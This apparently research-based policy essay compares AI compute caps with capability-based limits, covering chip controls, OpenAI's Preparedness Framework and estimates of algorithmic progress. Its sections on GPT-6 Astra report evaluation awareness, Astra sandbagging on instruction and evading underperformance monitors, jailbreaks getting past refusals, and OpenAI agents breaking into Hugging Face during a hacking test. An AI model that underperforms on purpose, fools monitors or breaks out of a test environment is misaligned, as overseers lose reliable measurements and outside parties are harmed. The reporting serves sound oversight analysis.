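### A planned exit and an unplanned collapse

AI Impacts says a cap could end abruptly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens a government into abandoning it. It recommends deciding in advance what follows the cap, ideally safety audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually.

Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. The philosopher Toby Ord would put the burden of proof on those who want to resume development. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he prefers a moratorium, which ends only when society finds a compelling case for ending it, to a pause,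 after which development resumes automatically.

Ord's rule protects against an early restart, but it can't keep a cap enforceable. If the evidence for safety arrives after the cap stops being enforceable, the first superintelligence may be built in secret. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh this danger against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

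The illustrative figures can help leaders decide when to restart. After five useful years, one more year of preparation reduces the risk from 10% to 8.7%. After ten, it reduces the risk from 5% to about 4.4%. At that point, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the chance of a secret catastrophe during that year is below about 0.6%. If the chance is higher, a planned restart is safer, even though researchers have more to learn. A government following this rule would restart before inspectors lost the ability to find violations.

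A planned exit also lets developers use the accumulated chips for safety. In Gan's pacing model, a developer that restarts a year late can match the original pace of progress with an eighth of its computing capacity instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. This requires someone with the authority to hold every developer to that share. If the cap collapses instead, nobody has that authority, and the developers most willing to break the rules have a head start.

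## The case that a cap can be made to last

Chips and training methods improve because people work on them, so advocates of a lasting cap see its expiry as a policy choice. Their programme combines restrictions on AI research with hardware controls meant to shrink the computing power outside monitored sites and keep it small.

### The stock of unmonitored chips

The stock of unmonitored chips grows when someone buys or diverts new ones and shrinks when old ones fail or their owners scrap them. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. The table shows how an initial stock of 100 units changes at three rates of leakage if a fifth of the unmonitored chips drop out every year.

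| New unmonitored units each year | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| 0 | 33 | 11 | 0 |

In the long run, the stock of hidden chips settles at five times the annual leak, so a small permanent leak eventually matters more than the chips inspectors missed at the start.

With no leak, the stock shrinks by 20% a year, and a hidden developer falls further behind as long as training efficiency improves by less than 25% a year. If efficiency triples every year, wear only slightly delays a hidden developer with a 250th of the necessary compute, who would catch up in a little over six years instead of five. The assumed 20% may also be too high. Data centres retire many chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and that reason disappears if chips stop improving.

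### Tracking new chips and collecting old ones

The controls start at the factory because so few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

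Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also limit annual output to replacements for old chips plus a modest expansion.

Factory tracking reduces the number of new chips that leak, but it doesn't cover chips that already exist. It also works only while the industry stays concentrated. China is building its own supply chain, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which such controls are practical is getting shorter.

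For existing chips, the draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would count a broken or surplus chip as working until they had certified its destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then hide it.

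This consolidation reduces the unmonitored stock once, at the beginning. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden developer needs enough chips for one training run, however small a share of the world's total they are. This is their reply to critics who would skip consolidation because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. At the rate chips are assumed to wear out, a third of those that governments miss would still be running after five years.

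### Sales to small buyers

Under MIRI's draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, provided they don't pool them with other people's chips or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but they wouldn't register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. That may be true at first, but small buyers can keep adding more. If they add chips equal to 5% of the original unmonitored stock each year, the stock never falls below a quarter of its starting size.

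The AI Futures Project's Plan A is stricter. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), it would require buyers of AI chips to register with the government, submit to inspections and get permission to resell. He adds that the Trump administration introduced some similar rules in January 2026, including a requirement that chipmakers check their customers' identities as banks do. Registration would close most of the legal leak, but it can't recover chips already supplied without records.

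### Chips that run only approved code

A chip can check programs' cryptographic signatures and run only those that an approved authority has signed. Phones and game consoles already have such restrictions. Some advocates would require them on every AI chip that costs more than about $1,000. A smuggled chip would then add to the unmonitored stock only if someone broke its protection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related design that spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit permits a limited amount of work, then disables part of the chip unless a regulator renews its licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another scheme, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

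Neither design is ready for use. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters a chip's work, and another four years for it to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If the compute requirement keeps falling threefold a year, it will have dropped about 420-fold after five and a half years and about 6,600-fold after eight. With only 10% improvement a year, it would roughly halve in eight years. Other measures therefore have to keep the cap enforceable until the new chips are common.

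Modifying old chips could be quicker. Scher and colleagues think it might take one to two years once the technology exists, if governments are already tracking the chips. Modifications wouldn't reach chips that governments can't locate.

### Slowing or stopping chip improvement

Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a hidden site with a fixed budget could afford about 35 times as much computing after ten years. Better chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes a site easier to hide. MIRI's draft would ban research on faster AI chips and on better ways of making them. If the ban worked, a violator who replaced a worn-out chip would get one that was no better.

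Ordinary devices could still become a problem if people bought many more of them. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and he thinks nobody could organise that secretly. He expects the computing power of consumer hardware to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. If consumer production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would limit it through tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or do both.

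That safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. After five years of threefold annual progress, 0.02 to 0.04% of the same devices would have enough computing power to train the same model. Linking them would still be very inefficient. Alexander notes that the largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips.

Plan A would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no company or country gains a runaway lead. Publication would spread efficiency gains to potential violators too, whereas MIRI's draft restricts such research. That spread is workable under Plan A because its capability ceiling rises over time, but it would not be workable under a cap meant to last.

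### A century or fifteen years

Even supporters of these controls disagree about how long the controls could delay intrusive monitoring of ordinary computers. The optimists say a hundred years or more. They expect governments to stop chip and algorithm research well before home computers become dangerous. Engineers would then have decades to develop hardware that blocks dangerous programs while keeping the owner's other activities private.

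Critics think 10 to 15 years is more likely. Manufacturers are already making laptops better at AI work because customers want them to transcribe speech and complete text. A violator could also use equipment a hundred or a thousand times as powerful as a laptop, and that equipment would still hardly look like a data centre. Keeping it from everyone would be difficult because matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, has many other uses. Violators could adapt general-purpose processors or a cluster built to render films.

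These forecasts differ mainly in how much progress they assume. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times the compute a hidden site can supply. The cap can last a century only if algorithms and hidden hardware together improve by no more than about 7% a year. If they improve by 60 to 100% a year, the gap closes in 10 to 15 years. Even if the gap is a million-fold, they can improve by only about 15% a year for the cap to last a century.

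A single discovery could also shorten the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. If progress is otherwise 7% a year, one more discovery of that size would use up almost 30 of the hundred years.

Some critics think a few theorists could make such a discovery without an industry behind them. The optimists reply that building a dangerous system will require industrial investment at some stage, so cutting off the money would be enough. If the critics are right, hardware controls can't guarantee that a cap will last anything close to a century. But if governments can hold total progress to 10% a year, a thousandfold gap would take 72 years to close, so 15 years looks too short an estimate.

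### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The optimists also claim that their rules would be no more invasive than nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The comparison is reasonable for chip factories and large data centres, which are few and mostly belong to large companies. However, inspectors at these sites would also have to work out what the chips were computing.

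Alexander compares Plan A's rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The medicine is still cheap, but doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages. He guesses that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the median for American industries to the 95th percentile, though most people would notice little of this.

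Both comparisons weaken as the rules reach smaller users. Nuclear safeguards mainly affect governments and plant operators, whereas a code-signing rule for every AI chip above $1,000 would affect gamers, students and small laboratories. Chipmakers could implement the rule without anyone entering a home, but an authority would still decide what people may run on their own machines. Phones and consoles are a weak precedent because no law requires their restrictions and customers can buy an unrestricted computer instead. Governments could preserve that choice by exempting general-purpose processors, but violators could then adapt those processors for AI.

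### Graphics cards and their owners

Alexander reassures readers that a device cheaper than an H100, which costs $40,000, almost certainly doesn't contain that type of chip. He also doubts that anyone could usefully combine hundreds of smaller chips to match one. He has a fair point about phones, but a top gaming card is probably within a factor of ten of an H100 in speed. Its main disadvantage is that it has less memory (32 gigabytes on Nvidia's RTX 5090, compared with 80 on an H100), which limits the size of the models it can easily train.

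MIRI's draft appears to cover such cards, because its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. It also limits an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of total memory, the equivalent of forty RTX 5090s. Few households own that many, but an animation studio or a gaming venue might own more, and would then have to house them in a declared facility.

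Exempting gaming cards would leave a large and growing stock of unmonitored computing power. Manufacturers could instead build future cards that block AI training, but many owners of home workstations would resent a chip that enforces someone else's rules. Hobbyists who build cheap computers from retired server equipment would also lose part of their supply, because MIRI's draft keeps old AI chips under control until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

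Cards people already own are a harder problem. Many will work for years if governments let people keep them. To collect them, governments would need purchase records and probably, in the end, searches of private homes. Alexander acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Unrestricted cards could invite similar enforcement if they became valuable contraband. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and they think it would be wrong to do so. This is partly why they propose restricting research instead.

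Waiting for old cards to wear out would avoid most of this intrusion, but governments would have to start early. If redesigned consumer chips took as long as the metering hardware for AI chips, they would need five and a half to eight years to become common, and many old cards would outlast that. A government might therefore have to restrict consumer hardware a decade before it became dangerous, burdening its owners on the basis of a forecast. Alexander suggests delaying the consumer measures until it is clear whether they are necessary. If a sudden gain in training efficiency then made them necessary, it would be too late to redesign the chips, and governments would have to choose between confiscating cards and accepting that the cap no longer worked.

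## The case for limiting capabilities instead of compute

A compute cap has to cover the smallest hardware that could train a dangerous model, so it may eventually reach gaming cards and home workstations. A model that can design a new pathogen is equally dangerous whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23. A capability-based limit would depend on what a model can do, so regulators wouldn't have to tighten it as training methods improve.

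Compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A few months later, the small model o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the small models in this series probably fall below the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Caputo (2025) explains in a working draft that regulators have been able to roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used in its initial training, but he sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

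### Writing the rule

To write a capability-based limit, a government has to define the forbidden ability, choose tests for it, and decide who runs them, when, and what happens after a positive result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary company policy, does all of this. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version sets two capability levels in each of three areas.

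| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
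| Self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable engineering assistant for each of them would | Fully automates AI research |

Some of these definitions have a fixed baseline. Help for a novice counts only if it goes beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If the baseline were current tools, each dangerous model already in use would make the next one look less dangerous. The safeguards required when a model meets a definition are less fixed. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

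OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Experts can then examine the model more closely. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They test before release, and during development if forecasts suggest that an unfinished model could already be dangerous.

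OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A High rating requires safeguards before release. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI has to stop developing the model until it has specified them.

OpenAI therefore writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments within two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has an interest in describing the situation as bleak. But even if every company had kept its word, a government would want independent testers, because a company loses money when its model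 fails a test.

An international capability limit would be especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count a rival's chips without learning how its models work. To test for a dangerous ability, they need access to the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Each government would have to let its main competitor's inspectors use the most dangerous form of its best system. A neutral testing body might make this easier, but both sides would have to trust it with their models.

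### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

The clearest practical case so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced one attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user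 full control of the operating system.

The rating led OpenAI to tighten controls and delay the model, but not to cancel it. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it improved its safeguards, and restarted a large run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

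In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has further filters behind them. A company may reasonably accept that failure rate for an ability that also helps defenders repair software, but it would be too high for an ability that could be fatal if anyone used it even once.

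### Bans, safeguards and rules for developers

A government could go further than OpenAI and ban possession of any model with a given ability. Such a ban would cover someone who downloads or steals a dangerous model, whereas a cap on training compute would cover only those who train one. A ban suits abilities that no safeguard can contain, and advocates of a compute cap think superintelligence is one. Requiring safeguards is more suitable for abilities with important legitimate uses, such as finding software flaws.

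The EU AI Act uses both compute and capability to regulate general-purpose models, but it doesn't cap either. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the legal threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of businesses that use it. The provider then has the same duties as if the model had crossed the threshold. The Commission can therefore respond to an unexpectedly capable small model without amending the threshold, provided that it knows the model exists.

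Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to the developer as a whole. Their sample statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models, so legislators would rarely need to revise the threshold. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat jointly controlled firms as one.

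An entity-based rule, which applies to a company rather than to each of its models, can address dangers that a test of a single model would miss. A foreign spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large one. A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens might get that knowledge from a weaker model. The company's duties could range from regular reports on new abilities to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, depending on how much risk legislators see.

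Ball and Ramakrishnan wouldn't normally make a dangerous ability the trigger for regulation, because a company that acquires duties only when it discovers such an ability has a reason not to look for one. An entity-based rule can require every large developer to test its models. This removes the incentive to skip the tests, but a company that faces restrictions after a bad result still has an incentive to test badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, though only with caution while experts disagree about how to measure those abilities.

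### Copies that nobody can prove are gone

The main objection to capability limits, and the reason MIRI chose a compute cap, is that testers can find a forbidden ability only after the model that has it exists. The government can order the developer to delete the model, but Barnett argues that even if the developer obeys, nobody may be able to prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

Ordinary training creates many copies of a model's parameters, because developers run copies on different chips and regularly save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole run wouldn't prove that every copy had been deleted, because someone might have extracted the parameters through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical signals such as a chip's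 power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Rival governments would therefore have to assume that copies survive and monitor the use of models as well as their training, which is much harder. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train but runs on eight, inspectors must find sites with eight. If algorithmic progress cut the compute requirement threefold a year, it would take about six and a half years to shrink the necessary site that much, whereas a single hidden copy does so immediately.

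This objection is strongest against a ban on possession. If the developer only has to add safeguards, it may keep the model, so nobody has to prove that it was deleted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation and monitoring of all internal work in which Astra uses tools. These measures make theft and misuse less likely, but they don't restrict a copy that has already left the company, because a thief can run it without them.

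Testing can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. A regulator who relies on tests therefore has to secure the test environment before anyone knows how capable the model is.

### Abilities that tests miss

A test shows what the testers got a model to do, which may be less than it can do. This difference matters more for a limit than for a product comparison, because someone may later connect the model to better tools, give it more time to reason or train it further. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in use. A regulator can allow for this by setting the forbidden score well below the dangerous level, but has to guess how large the margin should be, because it depends on improvements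 nobody has made yet.

Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, and a strict ban could then prohibit a harmless system. Barnett adds that experts struggle to translate benchmark results into levels of risk, which makes it hard to decide where to set a legal limit.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. When OpenAI replayed ordinary programming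 tasks in a simulation, Astra's rate of evaluation awareness was only 9.6%, but still more than three times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo's tests measured what Astra tends to do, whereas a capability limit concerns what it can do. Recognising a test affects a capability score only if the model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra can do this when told to, and can evade monitors built to detect such underperformance. Although the finding doesn't show that Astra hides abilities on its own initiative, it matters for a ban because a developer who wants a low score could give that instruction. Inspectors would therefore need to control how the developer prepares the model or examine its internal workings, rather than rely on its answers alone.

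Even good tests would let some dangerous models through. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of the dangerous models they examine, and their errors are independent. After ten dangerous models, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. With 99% detection, the chance is still about 10%. If one missed model could be fatal, governments would want to prevent most of the ten from being built.

### Testing and forecasting before training ends

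Supporters of capability limits may reply that testers can examine checkpoints during training and stop the run when scores approach the limit. OpenAI's framework already provides for such tests where forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that recent events have made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

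Training has to stop below the forbidden level, because a checkpoint that reaches that level is already a dangerous model. This works if the ability develops gradually, but Pistillo and colleagues describe a case where one did not. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters.

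A cyberattack may succeed only if every step works, but testers can count how many steps a model completes, and a regulator can treat partial success as a warning. Testers would still have to allow for later improvements, because a checkpoint that passes may become dangerous after comparatively little further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that training after the initial phase uses 10 to 20% of the total compute, and this training can add abilities that an early checkpoint lacks.

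Forecasting might provide an even earlier warning. Developers can apply scaling laws to a series of small models and extrapolate to a larger run. MIRI points out that the usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, measures how well a model predicts text but doesn't directly measure whether it can design a weapon. Forecasters therefore also need to connect loss to a practical ability. They can use benchmark scores for this, but only if the benchmark resembles real use.

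The extrapolation also assumes that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might be possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress in both, but not while both are improving rapidly. Under its draft agreement, inspectors would probably let declared runs use only methods that predate the agreement, which would help keep forecasts valid. Forecasts would therefore be most reliable under the kind of compute regime that a capability limit is meant to replace.

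### Compute as the first filter

A rule that combines compute and capability limits avoids some of these difficulties. Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only as a first filter, and capability tests could then determine how each model is treated. A developer would declare any run above a low compute threshold, submit a forecast, and let inspectors test checkpoints. Inspectors would stop the run or require safeguards if the model failed, but a model that passed could be deployed even if it was large.

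A filter can be much lower than a cap because developers who exceed it have their models tested rather than banned. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, it takes about four years longer to reach a filter set at a hundredth of the cap a government would otherwise have chosen. But lowering the filter means examining more models, and thorough tests need scarce experts. A quick automated check could clear most small models, though it would miss some dangerous ones that experts would have caught.

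The filter doesn't resolve the objection about deletion, because the deciding test still comes after training has begun. For abilities that must never exist, a government could keep a hard compute ceiling and use capability tests below it. The ceiling would prevent runs whose results nobody can forecast, and the tests would detect smaller models that were unexpectedly capable. This approach has most of the burdens of a compute cap, including the need to lower it, but an outdated ceiling would do less damage.

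Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another hybrid, in which the law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or spent at least $100 million on the compute for one. The rules would also apply to the company's smaller models, security and internal use of AI. Models like o3-mini would therefore be covered without anyone having to establish how much compute they took.

### Which developers the change reaches

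When developers declare their work, a capability limit solves several problems with a compute cap. Governments wouldn't have to agree on a new number every time training became more efficient, so a veto over lowering the cap would matter less. They could permit large models that pose little danger. They could also avoid most disputes about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed runs, computation that produces artificial training data, and learning that continues after a model's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such disputes to multiply.

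An undeclared developer is in the same position under either kind of rule.

| Training run | Under a compute cap | Under a capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, above the cap, harmless | Banned | Permitted |
| Declared, below the cap, dangerous | Permitted | Restricted if tests reveal the danger |
| Hidden, dangerous | Illegal if above the cap, but undetected | Illegal, but undetected |

A capability limit makes more of the dangerous training runs illegal, including those that use very little compute, but it doesn't make any of them easier to find. Nobody running a secret site would submit its model for testing, so enforcement would still break down at the same point as under a compute cap. The limit would help prosecutors if a site were discovered by other means, because they could act against a dangerous model without proving how much compute had gone into it.

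Entity-based rules miss small developers, even those that work openly. A cluster at the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft costs about 1/2,000 of the annual spending that would trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of the most advanced models.

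They also consider strict rules on possessing and using powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Enforcing a ban on possession could be even more intrusive than collecting graphics cards, because inspectors would be looking for a file of about a terabyte that its owner can copy and encrypt, and that uses no electricity until someone runs it.

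## How fast the compute requirement falls under a cap

The faster training methods improve, the less time a compute cap or a capability limit works against hidden developers. The usual assumption is that the compute requirement falls threefold a year, but that is a historical rate, and progress might be slower once large training runs are forbidden.

### Estimates of the past rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They took about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, compared how well each predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law of this form:

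L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by having each parameter and each word of text count for a fixed percentage more every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the gain in compute efficiency. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

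Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the same study after its data were updated. It also reports an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the calculation falsely assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which could bias the result in either direction. The study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it omits everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful.

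*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures skills instead of text prediction. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. It then treats capability as k × log(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. It estimates k from families of models that one developer trained in similar ways at different sizes, then uses the rise in b over time to calculate how much compute better methods have saved. According to Epoch AI, the compute requirement falls sixfold per year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family. The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

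Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler method and got a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most falls about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B using about a tenth of the training compute, and came out seven and a half months later.

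The individual lines range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and a critic told Scher that a method with such a wide spread can't be reliable. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic still expected about a 13-fold fall on the same measure over the following year, and agreed that threefold was too low. Epoch AI estimates about tenfold for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

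### Why catching up is faster than going first

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the increase that better methods bring in the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. A cap is meant to prevent capabilities that no model yet has, so the danger begins with frontier progress. Catch-up progress then determines how quickly others can follow.

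Later developers have an advantage because they know that the capability is possible and may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also use the first model to write training material or help with the engineering. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to pass one of his score levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less compute. Training methods didn't improve enough in that week to explain the difference.

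Distillation makes the catch-up rate look even higher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, and training it took only 3% as much compute. Efficiency estimates usually include only the smaller model's compute, so they would show a saving of more than thirtyfold. A developer without a teacher model would have to train one too, and would save no compute.

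Two other trends inflate the catch-up rate. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which uses inference compute in place of training compute. Developers also increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a newer model may match an older one's score without being as useful.

Under a cap, no lawful developer could train a stronger teacher model for distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones. Developers could still distill models from before the cap, many of which are public, so the best capabilities of those models might come within reach of small clusters within a few years. MIRI's draft accepts this risk because it treats existing models as safe. But developers seeking a capability beyond all of those models would have no teacher unless a violator had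 already trained one.

Nobody knows how much the lack of new teacher models to distill from would slow progress. The sixfold estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, and including them gives a similar result. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably stayed in the sample. Distillation seems to explain part of the difference between the sixfold estimate and Scher's, but it can't explain why most estimates are well above 1.

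### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small models, each with one modern component removed, and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because the inventions partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

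Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation by comparing two designs at a range of sizes. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated this widening gap to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions cut it by a factor of 2.6.

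The total improvement in methods is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the run, the new design and the balancing rule, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

These results suggest that part of the measured progress came from rising budgets. A developer who trained a larger Transformer every year gained a larger advantage over the LSTM every year, even if nobody had invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger modern models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, with no annual improvement. A cap would stop this kind of progress, but such progress would not have lowered the compute requirement from today's level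 anyway, because everyone already uses Transformers.

The LSTM comparison is uncertain because its 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure applies at more than 100,000 times their scale. Epoch AI also says that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. That year is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment with a cap, though developers could still use all the compute they owned for research and post-training.

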